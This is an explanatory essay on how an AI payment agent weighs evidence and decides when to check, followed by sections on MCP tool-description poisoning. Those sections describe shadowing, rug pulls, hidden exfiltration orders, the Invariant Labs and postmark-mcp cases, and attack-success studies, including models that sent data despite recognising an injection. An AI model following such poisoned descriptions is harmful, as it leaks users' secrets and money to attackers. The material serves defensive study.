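With x = 0.99 and no possibility of compromise, the ratio is 99. A 5% chance of compromise reduces it to about 17, and it could not exceed 20 even if the registry never made an honest mistake. Past a certain point, correcting clerical errors helps the agent little, and the company would gain more by restricting who can edit the database.

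### Sources that agree

When two confirmations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If a second such registry with the same error rates also listed the new account, the combined ratio would be 19.6 × 19.6, or about 384, and the probability would be about 0.9997. Two reports are independent here if, given the truth, one does not change the chance of the other.

Agreement on an improbable detail can be especially strong evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Bovens and Hartmann, analyses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a report from several independent witnesses deserves more confidence when it is unlikely than when it is likelier. Two unreliable clerks would hardly ever invent the same eighteen-digit number by chance. But a thief who can write to both clerks can make them agree every time, so their agreement is evidence against independent error but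 not against a common deceiver.

The same danger arises if a clerk copies new numbers from emails into the registry. The registry's confirmation then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the agent's probability at 0.90. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the clerk copied the number from the email, the probability of a false confirmation rises from 5% to 14.5%. The ratio falls from 19.6 to 6.8, and the posterior falls to 0.984. A small chance of copying lowers the ratio this much because false confirmations are otherwise rare.

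Sources can share evidence without copying each other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes an example in which two friends say there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes one on with some chance of error. The first friend raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard different reports, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. No number of further friends who heard that same report could raise it past 80%, because at best they establish what the report said.

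Pilditch and colleagues then add Danny, who talks to both friends and passes on a single conclusion. A listener who hears only Danny still needs to know whether the friends shared a weather report. The usual tool for such problems is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each. It does not supply the answer, because the modeller must already have put the right allowance for dependence into Danny's table. A sub-agent that reads several pages and returns one summary is in Danny's position, which is another reason to ask it for its sources.

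Asking the same source twice sometimes helps, even though it is an extreme case of dependence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive result from the same instrument always adds some support, because an instrument that answers at random is less likely to give two positives in a row than one. If the instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable (r), and an unreliable one has a 0.2 chance of reporting a positive (a), two positives from one instrument give a higher likelihood ratio (7.25) than one positive from each of two instruments (5.06). This result doesn't carry over to a database that returns the same stored row each time, because their model assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a new random answer to each query.

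Developers often have an agent ask a second language model, or poll several and take the majority answer. Models' errors overlap too much for this to count as independent confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Mistaken agreement was 1.8 times as common as chance would predict, which cuts the likelihood ratio of a second model's agreement by at least that factor. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

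Later results support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Choosing models for diversity may help somewhat. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, and that a more varied group can do better if they are not. It also derives a lower bound on the uncertainty that remains however many models are added.

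Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average is then as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested fifteen models on rough numerical estimates, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme items. At 0.65, fifteen models are worth about one and a half independent ones, and a thousand would be worth hardly any more.

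### The action threshold

After the registry's independent confirmation, the agent is 99.4% sure that the account is genuine. Whether that is sure enough to pay depends on what the company stands to gain and lose. Suppose paying today earns an early-payment discount of 200 if the account is genuine and loses 50,000 if it is not, while holding the payment gains and loses nothing.

Doctors face the same kind of choice when they must treat or not treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the solution that Pauker and Kassirer gave in 1975. In general form, let B be the benefit of acting instead of waiting when the claim is true, and H the harm of acting instead of waiting when it is false. With probability p that the claim is true, acting has the higher expected value if

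pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

The agent should make the payment only if its confidence is above 50,000 / 50,200, or about 0.996. Its confidence is 0.994, so it should not pay yet. Paying would have an expected value of about −83, because the roughly 1 in 177 chance of losing 50,000 outweighs the nearly certain gain of 200.

In terms of odds, the agent should act when the posterior odds exceed H/B, which is 250 here. Starting from odds of 9, it needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 27.8, and the registry provides only 19.6. Each action has its own threshold. Drafting the payment might save 5 if the account is genuine and cost 20 to undo if it is not, so a probability of 0.8 would justify it. The agent can reasonably draft the payment but refuse to send it.

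Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails if the harms have already been weighted by their probability. The company should enter the full 50,000, not a smaller sum discounted because fraud is rare.

### The value of a check

The agent can also ask a person to telephone the supplier on its old number. Suppose the call costs 15 in staff time and establishes for certain whether the account is genuine. The company then pays and gains 200 if it is, and keeps its money if it isn't. The expected value of calling is 0.994 × 200 − 15, or about 184, compared with 0 for holding the payment and −83 for sending it, so the agent should ask for the call.

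In general, a check is worth the improvement it brings to the later decision:

value of check = Σ P(result) × (best expected value given that result) − (best expected value now)

The sum runs over the possible results, and the check is worth buying if this value exceeds its cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the expected value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, from that of sample information, which a particular imperfect study would provide. The expected value of perfect information is the most any check can be worth. In the payment case, this limit is 0.90 × 200 = 180 before the agent consults the registry.

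The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that the value of a free check is never negative. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. An agent that sees the result can still do whatever it would have done without it, so its best plan can't be worse on average. If the same action would be best whatever the result, the check is worth nothing, however much it changes the agent's beliefs.

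Checking the registry would not change what the agent should do. If nobody can make the call, the agent should hold the payment at the current probability of 0.90, at 0.994 if the registry confirms the new account, and at 0.16 if the registry doesn't list it. If the call is possible, the agent should ask for it after either result, since even at 0.16 the call is worth 0.16 × 200 − 15, or about 17. The agent could therefore skip the registry and go straight to the telephone. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) observed several current models making the mistake of paying for a check whose results all lead to the same action.

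If the invoice were smaller and a fraud cost 20,000 instead of 50,000, the action threshold would be 0.990, and a confirmation from the registry would justify payment. Consulting the registry would then be worth about 76 if no telephone were available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how an imperfect test splits the single threshold in two. The test is useful only when the prior lies between them, because a positive result would not justify acting below the lower threshold and a negative result would not prevent it above the upper one. With the original 50,000 at stake, those thresholds for a free registry query are about 0.927 and 0.9999, so the agent's prior of 0.90 is slightly too low.

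The case changes if the clerk may have copied the registry entry from the email:

| Chance that the clerk copied the email | Probability that the account is genuine | Expected value of paying now | Expected value of calling first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.994 | −83 | 184 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.984 | −610 | 182 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.944 | −2,593 | 174 |
| Certain | 0.90 | −4,820 | 165 |

Calling is the best choice in every row, and its value hardly changes. An agent that pays as soon as it is confident enough is far more vulnerable to a mistake about independence than one that asks for the call.

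Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a free search can have negative value for a real agent, although it cannot for an ideal one. One condition is that the check must not change the thing it checks. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry. An agent that tests a payment tool by sending a real payment makes a similar mistake, and one that emails a suspicious sender for confirmation may warn a thief. The agent must also expect to update correctly on the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who knows that a mindworm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This is less far-fetched for a language model, because a page it opens as a check may contain a prompt injection that takes over its behaviour.

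### Scoring an agent's probabilities

These calculations assume that when the agent assigns a probability of 0.9, the claim is true about nine times in ten. Developers can test this once they know the outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

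Lower scores are better. An agent that believes a claim with probability p gets its lowest expected score by stating exactly p, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Statisticians call such a score "proper".

Expected calibration error measures only how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. To calculate it, the developer groups predictions by stated probability, then for each group finds the gap between the average stated probability and the fraction of claims that were true, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

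Suppose two agents judge the same ten new accounts, of which six are genuine. The first agent assigns 0.9 to five accounts, all genuine, and 0.3 to the other five, of which one is genuine. Its Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.09. In each group, the assigned probability differs from the fraction of genuine accounts by 0.1, so its calibration error is 0.1. The second agent assigns 0.6 to every account. Its calibration error is 0, but its Brier score is 0.24. A developer who selected agents by calibration error alone would choose the second agent, even though giving every account the same probability doesn't help decide which suppliers to pay.

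Neither score is a good measure of rare, expensive mistakes. If the right probability is 0.994 and the agent states 0.999, its expected Brier score is worse by about 0.00002. But 0.999 is above the payment threshold, so an agent choosing between paying and holding would send the money, at an expected loss of 83. A good average score over hundreds of ordinary reports is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe with large payments.

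### When the probabilities are unknown

One objection is that no real agent knows these numbers. The agent should not pay on a registry match alone if the registry confirms 5% of false accounts, but it should if the rate is 3.5%. Few companies could tell these rates apart. Even if the registry had confirmed five of a hundred known frauds, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2% to 11%. And if thieves learn that a registry match leads to payment, more of them will try to get into the registry, and last year's rate will be too low.

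One reply is that the agent often needs only bounds on the probability p. Calling is better than holding when 200p exceeds 15, which means p is above 0.075. It is better than paying when 50,000(1 − p) exceeds 15, which means p is below 0.9997. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.999 can therefore ask for the call with confidence. The exact figures matter much more when the only choices are to pay or hold. A cheap, decisive check saves the agent from estimating them, but many tasks have none.

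*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability, given the plausible rules for how such agents should choose. Such an agent may prefer to avoid free evidence, which seems irrational. This is mostly a theoretical worry for the payment agent, because calling is the best choice across nearly the whole range.

Another reply is to estimate the rates from track records. Simulations by Merdes and colleagues suggest that nothing substitutes well for known outcomes. Their simulated agents received ten reports from one source and revised their trust according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. With no prior information about the claim, they were barely more accurate than an agent that kept its trust fixed at about 0.66. None of them detected a systematic liar, because an agent that starts out mildly trusting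 one comes to believe its lies and then trusts it more. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models solves the problem when there is no record of past success. The company would therefore need to log which payments turned out to be fraudulent.

An agent can also use rules that need no probabilities. The most cautious is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent following this rule would hold every payment, since a call might cost 15 and achieve nothing, and the company would never pay anyone. A better rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded. Paying risks a regret of 50,000 and holding a regret of 200, while calling has a regret of 15 whether or not the account is genuine, so the agent would call. It would also call about accounts that the company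 has used safely for ten years, where the fee is probably wasted, so the rule suits unfamiliar cases better than routine ones.

For hostile sources, the company can apply the worst case to the evidence instead of the action by having the agent assign a ratio of 1 to any confirmation that the email's sender could have influenced. This requires the host to track where data came from. The agent then ignores the registry unless it knows that the entry did not come from the email, and keeps its belief at 0.90. This discards good evidence whenever the clerk was careful. By the figures above, the loss is zero while someone can still make the call, and about 76 on the smaller invoice when nobody can.

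## Tool descriptions that mislead agents

The payment agent reads the tool's description to decide whether to query the registry, before it has any match to weigh. That description is also testimony, and a false one can do more damage than a false result, because the model reads it before acting and may apply it to calls to other tools.

### Why descriptions carry unusual weight

Since the model reads every connected tool's description, a description can change what the model does even if it never calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this problem "line jumping" because the text reaches the model before safeguards such as user approval of tool calls can apply.

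Models also have good reason to follow some of what a description says, since a model that ignored all instructions for calling tools couldn't use them. An instruction that would be out of place in a supplier's email therefore looks normal in a description. According to Luca Beurer-Kellner, a security researcher who helped discover the problem, most clients join all the descriptions into a single prompt, and the model treats them as part of its system context, which also contains the developer's instructions.

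Users seldom catch misleading tool descriptions, because approval dialogs show the call the model is about to make, not the descriptions that led to it. In April 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also showed users that a tool existed but not its description.

### How attackers use descriptions

Suppose the company gives its payment agent a currency converter from an outside provider. The provider, or somebody who has taken over its server, could hide an instruction in the converter's description, such as to read a file of passwords and copy its contents into a spare field of the conversion request. This is the simplest form of tool poisoning, which is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that the most effective descriptions in its tests named a legitimate tool, gave a specific destination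 for the data and offered a reason, such as compliance logging.

An attacker can also use one tool's description to change how the agent uses another tool. Researchers call this shadowing. The converter's description might contain a false rule that all payments must go through a clearing account, which the attacker owns. The agent would then send the attacker money with the company's payment tool. The log would contain only calls to trusted tools, because the agent would never need to call the converter.

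In a "rug pull", the provider waits until the user has approved the server, then replaces a harmless tool description with a harmful one. Reading the original description carefully doesn't protect users unless their host reports the change.

A provider can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. An agent choosing between two supplier registries has to rely largely on their descriptions, and a dishonest provider can describe its own registry as the official and most secure one. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, classifies such claims as a form of description poisoning. It also lists text hidden in invisible characters, which a model can read but a human reviewer cannot see.

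### Demonstrations and real cases

The security company Invariant Labs published the first attacks on April 1, 2025, in its *MCP Security Notification*, which introduced the term "tool poisoning". The researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and a file of server settings, which often holds passwords, and to pass both along in an extra text field. The agent followed these instructions when the user asked for a sum. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but hid most of what the agent was sending, including the key.

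In a second demonstration, the researchers also connected a trusted email tool. The addition tool's description now contained a false technical rule about email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user named a different recipient.

A week later, Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a rug pull in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). An agent had access to a user's WhatsApp account and to an unrelated server that offered a trivia tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it but changed the second time the server started. Although the agent never called the malicious server, it sent the user's next message to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The approval dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number, but the message looked like a one-word greeting because a long run of spaces had pushed the history past the edge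 of the window.

These were all demonstrations on the researchers' own machines, and nobody lost any data. Invariant Labs sells security software for agents, so it had an interest in alarming its readers. But it published its code, so anyone can repeat the attacks.

The postmark-mcp case of September 2025 involved real users, and the fault lay in the tool's code rather than its description. Somebody copied the genuine MCP server of Postmark, a service that sends email for companies, and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that found the problem, traced it to a single line in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, lists the same version and method. Postmark said it had no involvement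 in the package.

A description of postmark-mcp as a tool that sends email would have been true before and after the change, but afterward it would have omitted the extra recipient. The agent's call was harmless too, since the server's code added the recipient and was not visible to any model. A host that compared the old and new descriptions would have detected no change.

The extent of the harm is unclear. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day were affected, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi called this a guess, and neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim.

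The fifteen clean versions before the theft may have taken only two days to publish. Koi presents them as a record that earned developers' trust over months, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. Goldman valued track records because outsiders can check whether a prediction came true. Version numbers don't allow such a check, because a developer can publish as many versions as they like.

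The reports from 2026 are less specific. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance agent much like the payment agent. A team connects an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Somebody later changes the server's description, adding an order to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent sends the summary to the server, which returns a normal-looking answer. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques in 2026, but it names no affected organisation, and the story reads as an illustration.

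The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) summarises a report that attackers spent four months using imitation MCP servers to steal credentials. However, according to the entry's classification note, the underlying article describes no actual incident. Experiments therefore provide much better evidence of the threat from poisoned descriptions than documented losses do. Losses could be undercounted, since an attack like the one on WhatsApp leaves a log of ordinary calls to trusted tools.

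### The MCPTox experiments

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of how often poisoned descriptions work. They took 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers, wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models, and checked each case by hand. In every case the model saw a server's genuine tools plus one poisoned tool, received an innocent request, and replied with a tool call. The attack counted as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action. Calling the poisoned tool counted as a failed attack, because a user would be more likely to notice it.

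The cases followed three patterns. In the first, the user asked for something the poisoned tool appeared to offer, such as the time, and the tool's description contained an instruction to read a private file first. In the second, the description presented the poisoned tool as a background security check that applied whenever the user did something else, such as creating a file. In the third, the description contained a false rule that changed one detail of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient.

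Across 20 settings (16 models, four of them tested with step-by-step reasoning both on and off), the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. The most effective pattern was changing one detail of a legitimate call, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such changes are hard to notice because the call is otherwise what the user wanted. This would make a payment to a thief hard for the payment agent to notice, since it differs from a correct one only in the account number.

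Models hardly ever recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model usually carried on with the user's request. In 18.9% of failures, however, it called the poisoned tool, so the description had still influenced it. Emphatic wording made little difference. Adding a standard phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised the attacks' average success rate by 2.6 percentage points.

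These figures show how models respond to a poisoned description, not how often real servers contain one. The researchers recorded only the call each model wrote and did not carry it out. A host or user might have blocked some of those calls.

### Orders that fail when moved

InjecAgent, an earlier test, puts the attack in a tool's result. Wang and colleagues also tried its orders in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. With reasoning on, the model Qwen3-8b obeyed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the orders written for MCPTox. With reasoning off, it obeyed 0.0% and 14.0%, respectively.

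One explanation is that a result is the newest text in the conversation when the model chooses its next action, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. Another is that the InjecAgent orders consist only of an action. A bare command to send a file somewhere can look like the next step when it appears in a result, but in a description it looks like one more thing the tool can do, and nothing prompts the model to do it. The MCPTox descriptions also said when to act and gave a plausible reason, for example that a file had to be read before any file operation as a security check.

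Wang and colleagues used only one model and did not test these explanations separately, for instance by adding a condition to the InjecAgent orders. Still, the wording probably matters more than the position. Position alone cannot explain the failures, because the MCPTox orders were in the same position and often worked.

Invariant Labs had the reverse difficulty, moving an attack from a tool description to a tool result. Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, it tried a similar one without a malicious server, using only a WhatsApp message that the agent would read as a tool result. The text from the description didn't work until the researchers rewrote it to look like the end of a message record. They suspected that models give results less authority than descriptions, perhaps because developers train them to rank instructions by source, and that results are less prominent in the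 model's context. Wang and colleagues assume that results are more prominent. Neither team measured this, but both found that an attack has to be written for the place where it will appear. A model that ignores instructions in web pages may therefore still follow them in tool descriptions, so developers need to test both.

### Whether more capable models are easier to mislead

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which they tested in four sizes, given here in billions of parameters:

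| Qwen3 model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, since the 14b model did better than the 8b model and the 235b model did better than the 32b one. The 235b model uses only 22 billion parameters at a time, but the 14b model is still an exception when the models are ranked by the number of parameters in use.

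The weaker models' low scores may also have little to do with good judgement. To follow a hidden instruction, a model has to notice it in one tool's description, remember it when the user asks for something else, and call a second tool correctly. A model that can't do all this will seem safe. If this explains the low scores, vulnerability might rise as models learn to follow complicated instructions and then fall as they learn to recognise which ones to reject.

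Results from 2026 fit this explanation for some developers' models. In July, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models using eleven popular agent frameworks and one direct connection to a model. They used 45 attack scenarios and let the tools actually run. Each agent could access a folder containing a planted secret, and a separate server recorded any request that reached the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored runs. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, 0.4%, and Amazon's Nova Pro the highest, 49.7%.

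In most of the successful attacks, the agent made the harmful call but nothing reached the recording server, often because the attacker's tool was a dummy that sent no data. The secret itself reached the server in 12.1% of the successful attacks. This is a stricter test than MCPTox, although their figures are not directly comparable.

Claude Opus 4.8 provides the clearest evidence against the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in 8 of its 530 runs. It explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned tool description, so it had evidently understood the malicious instructions and rejected them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did this in MCPTox.

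Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, also compared older and newer models. They measured how often an agent called an unnecessary tool whose description presented it as a compulsory step. Together, the two studies suggest that the trend depends on the developer:

| Study | Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
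| Shaikh and Montaruli | Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 75% | Claude Opus 4.6: 38% |
| Lee and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.4: 78% |

The OpenAI difference is too small to mean much, since each rate seems to come from about forty runs. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developer's investment in safety training is the most likely cause of the differences, though they could not observe that training. They also warn that models may become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions. Mistral's results fit this warning, but Anthropic's do not.

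The lowest rates may understate how vulnerable the models are. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The tests differed in many ways, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each model could complete the tasks without an attack, so R1's rate may have been low because it was bad at using the tools. Poor tool use doesn't explain Opus 4.8's result, given its refusals. However, all 45 scenarios built on published techniques, and newer models may have seen similar ones in training, so an attacker with a new technique could succeed more often.

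An agent can also recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only ten times, but in four of those runs the model described the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. In nine of the 12 setups, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 checked the content of tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios.

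Attackers did not need to hide their text cleverly. Invisible characters failed in all 209 runs, although catalogues such as *MCP-38* list them among the common methods. Orders in Chinese or German, presented as compliance rules, worked 66.0% of the time. A user who could see the descriptions would notice those orders, even if they might not understand them.

### Winning the choice between tools

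A model that refuses every improper order still has to choose which tools to call. Lee and colleagues studied this choice using WebMCP, a related protocol that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. The attacker in their study controlled a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and used it to add a tool. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as emailing a sales report or completing an online purchase, that required only the page's own tools.

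When the added tool had a neutral name and description, no agent ever called it. When its description presented it as a step that always comes before a legitimate one, agents called it 59% of the time on average, and every such call sent data to the attacker. The agents still finished the user's task in 81% of runs, so many users would have seen nothing wrong. A plausible workplace name with milder wording worked 39% of the time.

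Models differed in which descriptions led them to call the tool. In one version, the researchers buried the instruction in a 1,203-word description padded with references to security standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the tool in 72% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 35%, but Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Some hosts try to limit an agent's exposure to misleading descriptions with a router, a program that selects a few relevant tools for each task, but the router also has to rely on descriptions. In a small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) added one poisoned tool to a catalogue. A router built on a language model selected the tool for all 39 tasks when its description included an instruction to always select it, and for none when the wording was softer. A different router, which scored each tool's relevance and had extra training for the job, still selected the poisoned tool for 62% of tasks. The pilot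 used only one poisoned tool, so these rates may not hold for others.

Crude demands of this kind should be easy to catch. Ordinary boasting is harder to catch, because honest providers also praise their tools, and descriptions are meant partly to help agents choose. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites research in which wording that signalled a preference shifted models towards an attacker's tools even when trusted alternatives were available. For the payment agent, a registry's claim to be the official source of suppliers' bank details is very weak evidence. A fraudulent registry would make the claim at least as readily as an honest one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The company, not the provider, decides which registry is official, and it can name that registry in the agent's instructions.

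### What a description is evidence of

A tool's description is often good evidence of what the tool does, because its author normally knows how the tool works and, if honest, wants agents to use it correctly. But the description is poor evidence that the author is honest, since the makers of postmark-mcp and of the genuine server could describe their tools in the same words.

A tool provider's authority covers only calls to its own tool. The converter's provider has no right to decide where the company's payments go and no special knowledge of the payment tool. If payments had to go through a clearing account, that requirement should appear in the payment tool's own description. The agent can therefore disregard any instructions about payments in the converter's description.

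Honest descriptions also mention other tools, so banning all such references would be too strict. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged orders, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine were flagged because they referred to a related tool, for example to recommend a newer way of reading files. A more workable rule would let providers explain how their own tools fit together but give them no authority over other providers' tools. The agent can apply this rule only if the host marks which server each description came from.

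Attackers can also word an order as a statement of fact. For example, an attacker could write in the converter's description that payments fail without the clearing account. An agent that believed this would use the account to carry out the user's request, just as it would pay the thief whose email contained only a new account number. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed several descriptions worded as policies. The agent therefore also has to consider whether the converter's provider could know this, and check the claim against the payment tool's documentation or with the user.

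In Microsoft's example, the attacker asks for an invoice summary in an extra field, which looks like part of the tool's own format. A provider's right to define a field doesn't entitle it to whatever data it wants there. The analyst asked about one supplier, and checking that supplier's bank details doesn't require thirty unpaid invoices. The agent could notice the mismatch by comparing the data requested with the task, even if it believed the story about fraud detection.

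Software developers disagree about who should guard against misleading tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected them all. The makers of LangChain, the most widely used framework in the study, said their library should pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft and the company behind the Haystack framework said users should connect only to servers they trust. The maintainers of MCP's software libraries said hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls.

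Costa and colleagues trust tool descriptions, which is riskier with an outside server because its owner can rewrite a description the day after the company vets it. Storing a fingerprint of the approved text would let the host detect the change, but not determine whether the original was true.

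## What annotations, signatures and receipts can establish about a tool

A host can learn something about a tool from a stored fingerprint. Other devices show who wrote a text or that a call took place, but none of these devices shows that the text is true. The simplest is the annotation, in which the provider declares how its tool behaves.

### Four hints and their defaults

MCP has had four annotations about behaviour since March 2025. Each is a yes-or-no field that the provider may leave out. In its March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project listed the defaults and suggested what a host could do with each:

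| Annotation | Question | Answer if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, instead of only adding to it? | Yes | If yes, warn the user |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
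| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes | If yes, examine its output for untrusted content |

The defaults are worst-case values, so a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and may return text written by strangers.

Even an honest provider can find the last question hard to answer, because what counts as "outside" depends on where the server runs. The company's supplier registry runs on the company's own network, so the provider may reasonably mark it as closed. But if a clerk copies account numbers into the registry from emails, it still returns data that came from outsiders.

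### The dispute over untrusted hints

The specification says that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When reviewers discussed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but added, "I wonder how a client makes use of this flag". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title, which is the tool's display name. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The documentation for the official C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position and advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's annotations.

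Hosts that follow MCP's defaults gain little from one possible answer to Spahr-Summers, which is to believe an unknown provider's warnings and ignore its reassurances. The reasoning behind this answer is that a malicious provider gains by declaring a dangerous tool safe, but gains little by declaring a safe tool dangerous. However, these hosts already assume that tools are dangerous, so a warning gives them almost no new information, though it might make an approval prompt more specific. Only reassuring hints would change what they do, and those are worthless from an unknown provider. Hosmer was therefore nearly right for hosts that follow the defaults.

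The project's post makes an exception for titles, on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems too relaxed to me for payment tools, where a title such as "Official bank check" might appear just where the user decides whether to approve a call.

### What hosts do with the hints

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 open-source hosts and agent-building libraries handle an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Seven of those ask the user before ordinary calls whether or not the tool is marked, and the other 32 have no approval step by default. Of the remaining two, Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code leaves that decision to a language model. Marking a tool as harmless can have more effect than marking it as destructive. Visual Studio Code normally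 asks before a call but doesn't if the tool is marked read-only, so a provider can avoid the prompt by falsely applying that label.

Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 hosts that were complete applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without any enforced human approval. If every host required approval except for tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose annotations label them as safe. The study assumes honest servers, but a malicious provider could avoid the approval requirement by adding one false label to its tool.

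The 5.4% covers only tools that an automatic filter flagged as possibly destructive. If the tools it missed were included, the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%. Users would also see many more prompts, and people approve frequent prompts with little thought. Among flagged tools that proved harmless, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

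Providers use annotations unevenly. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry and found that annotation fields were widely used. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools in a different sample.

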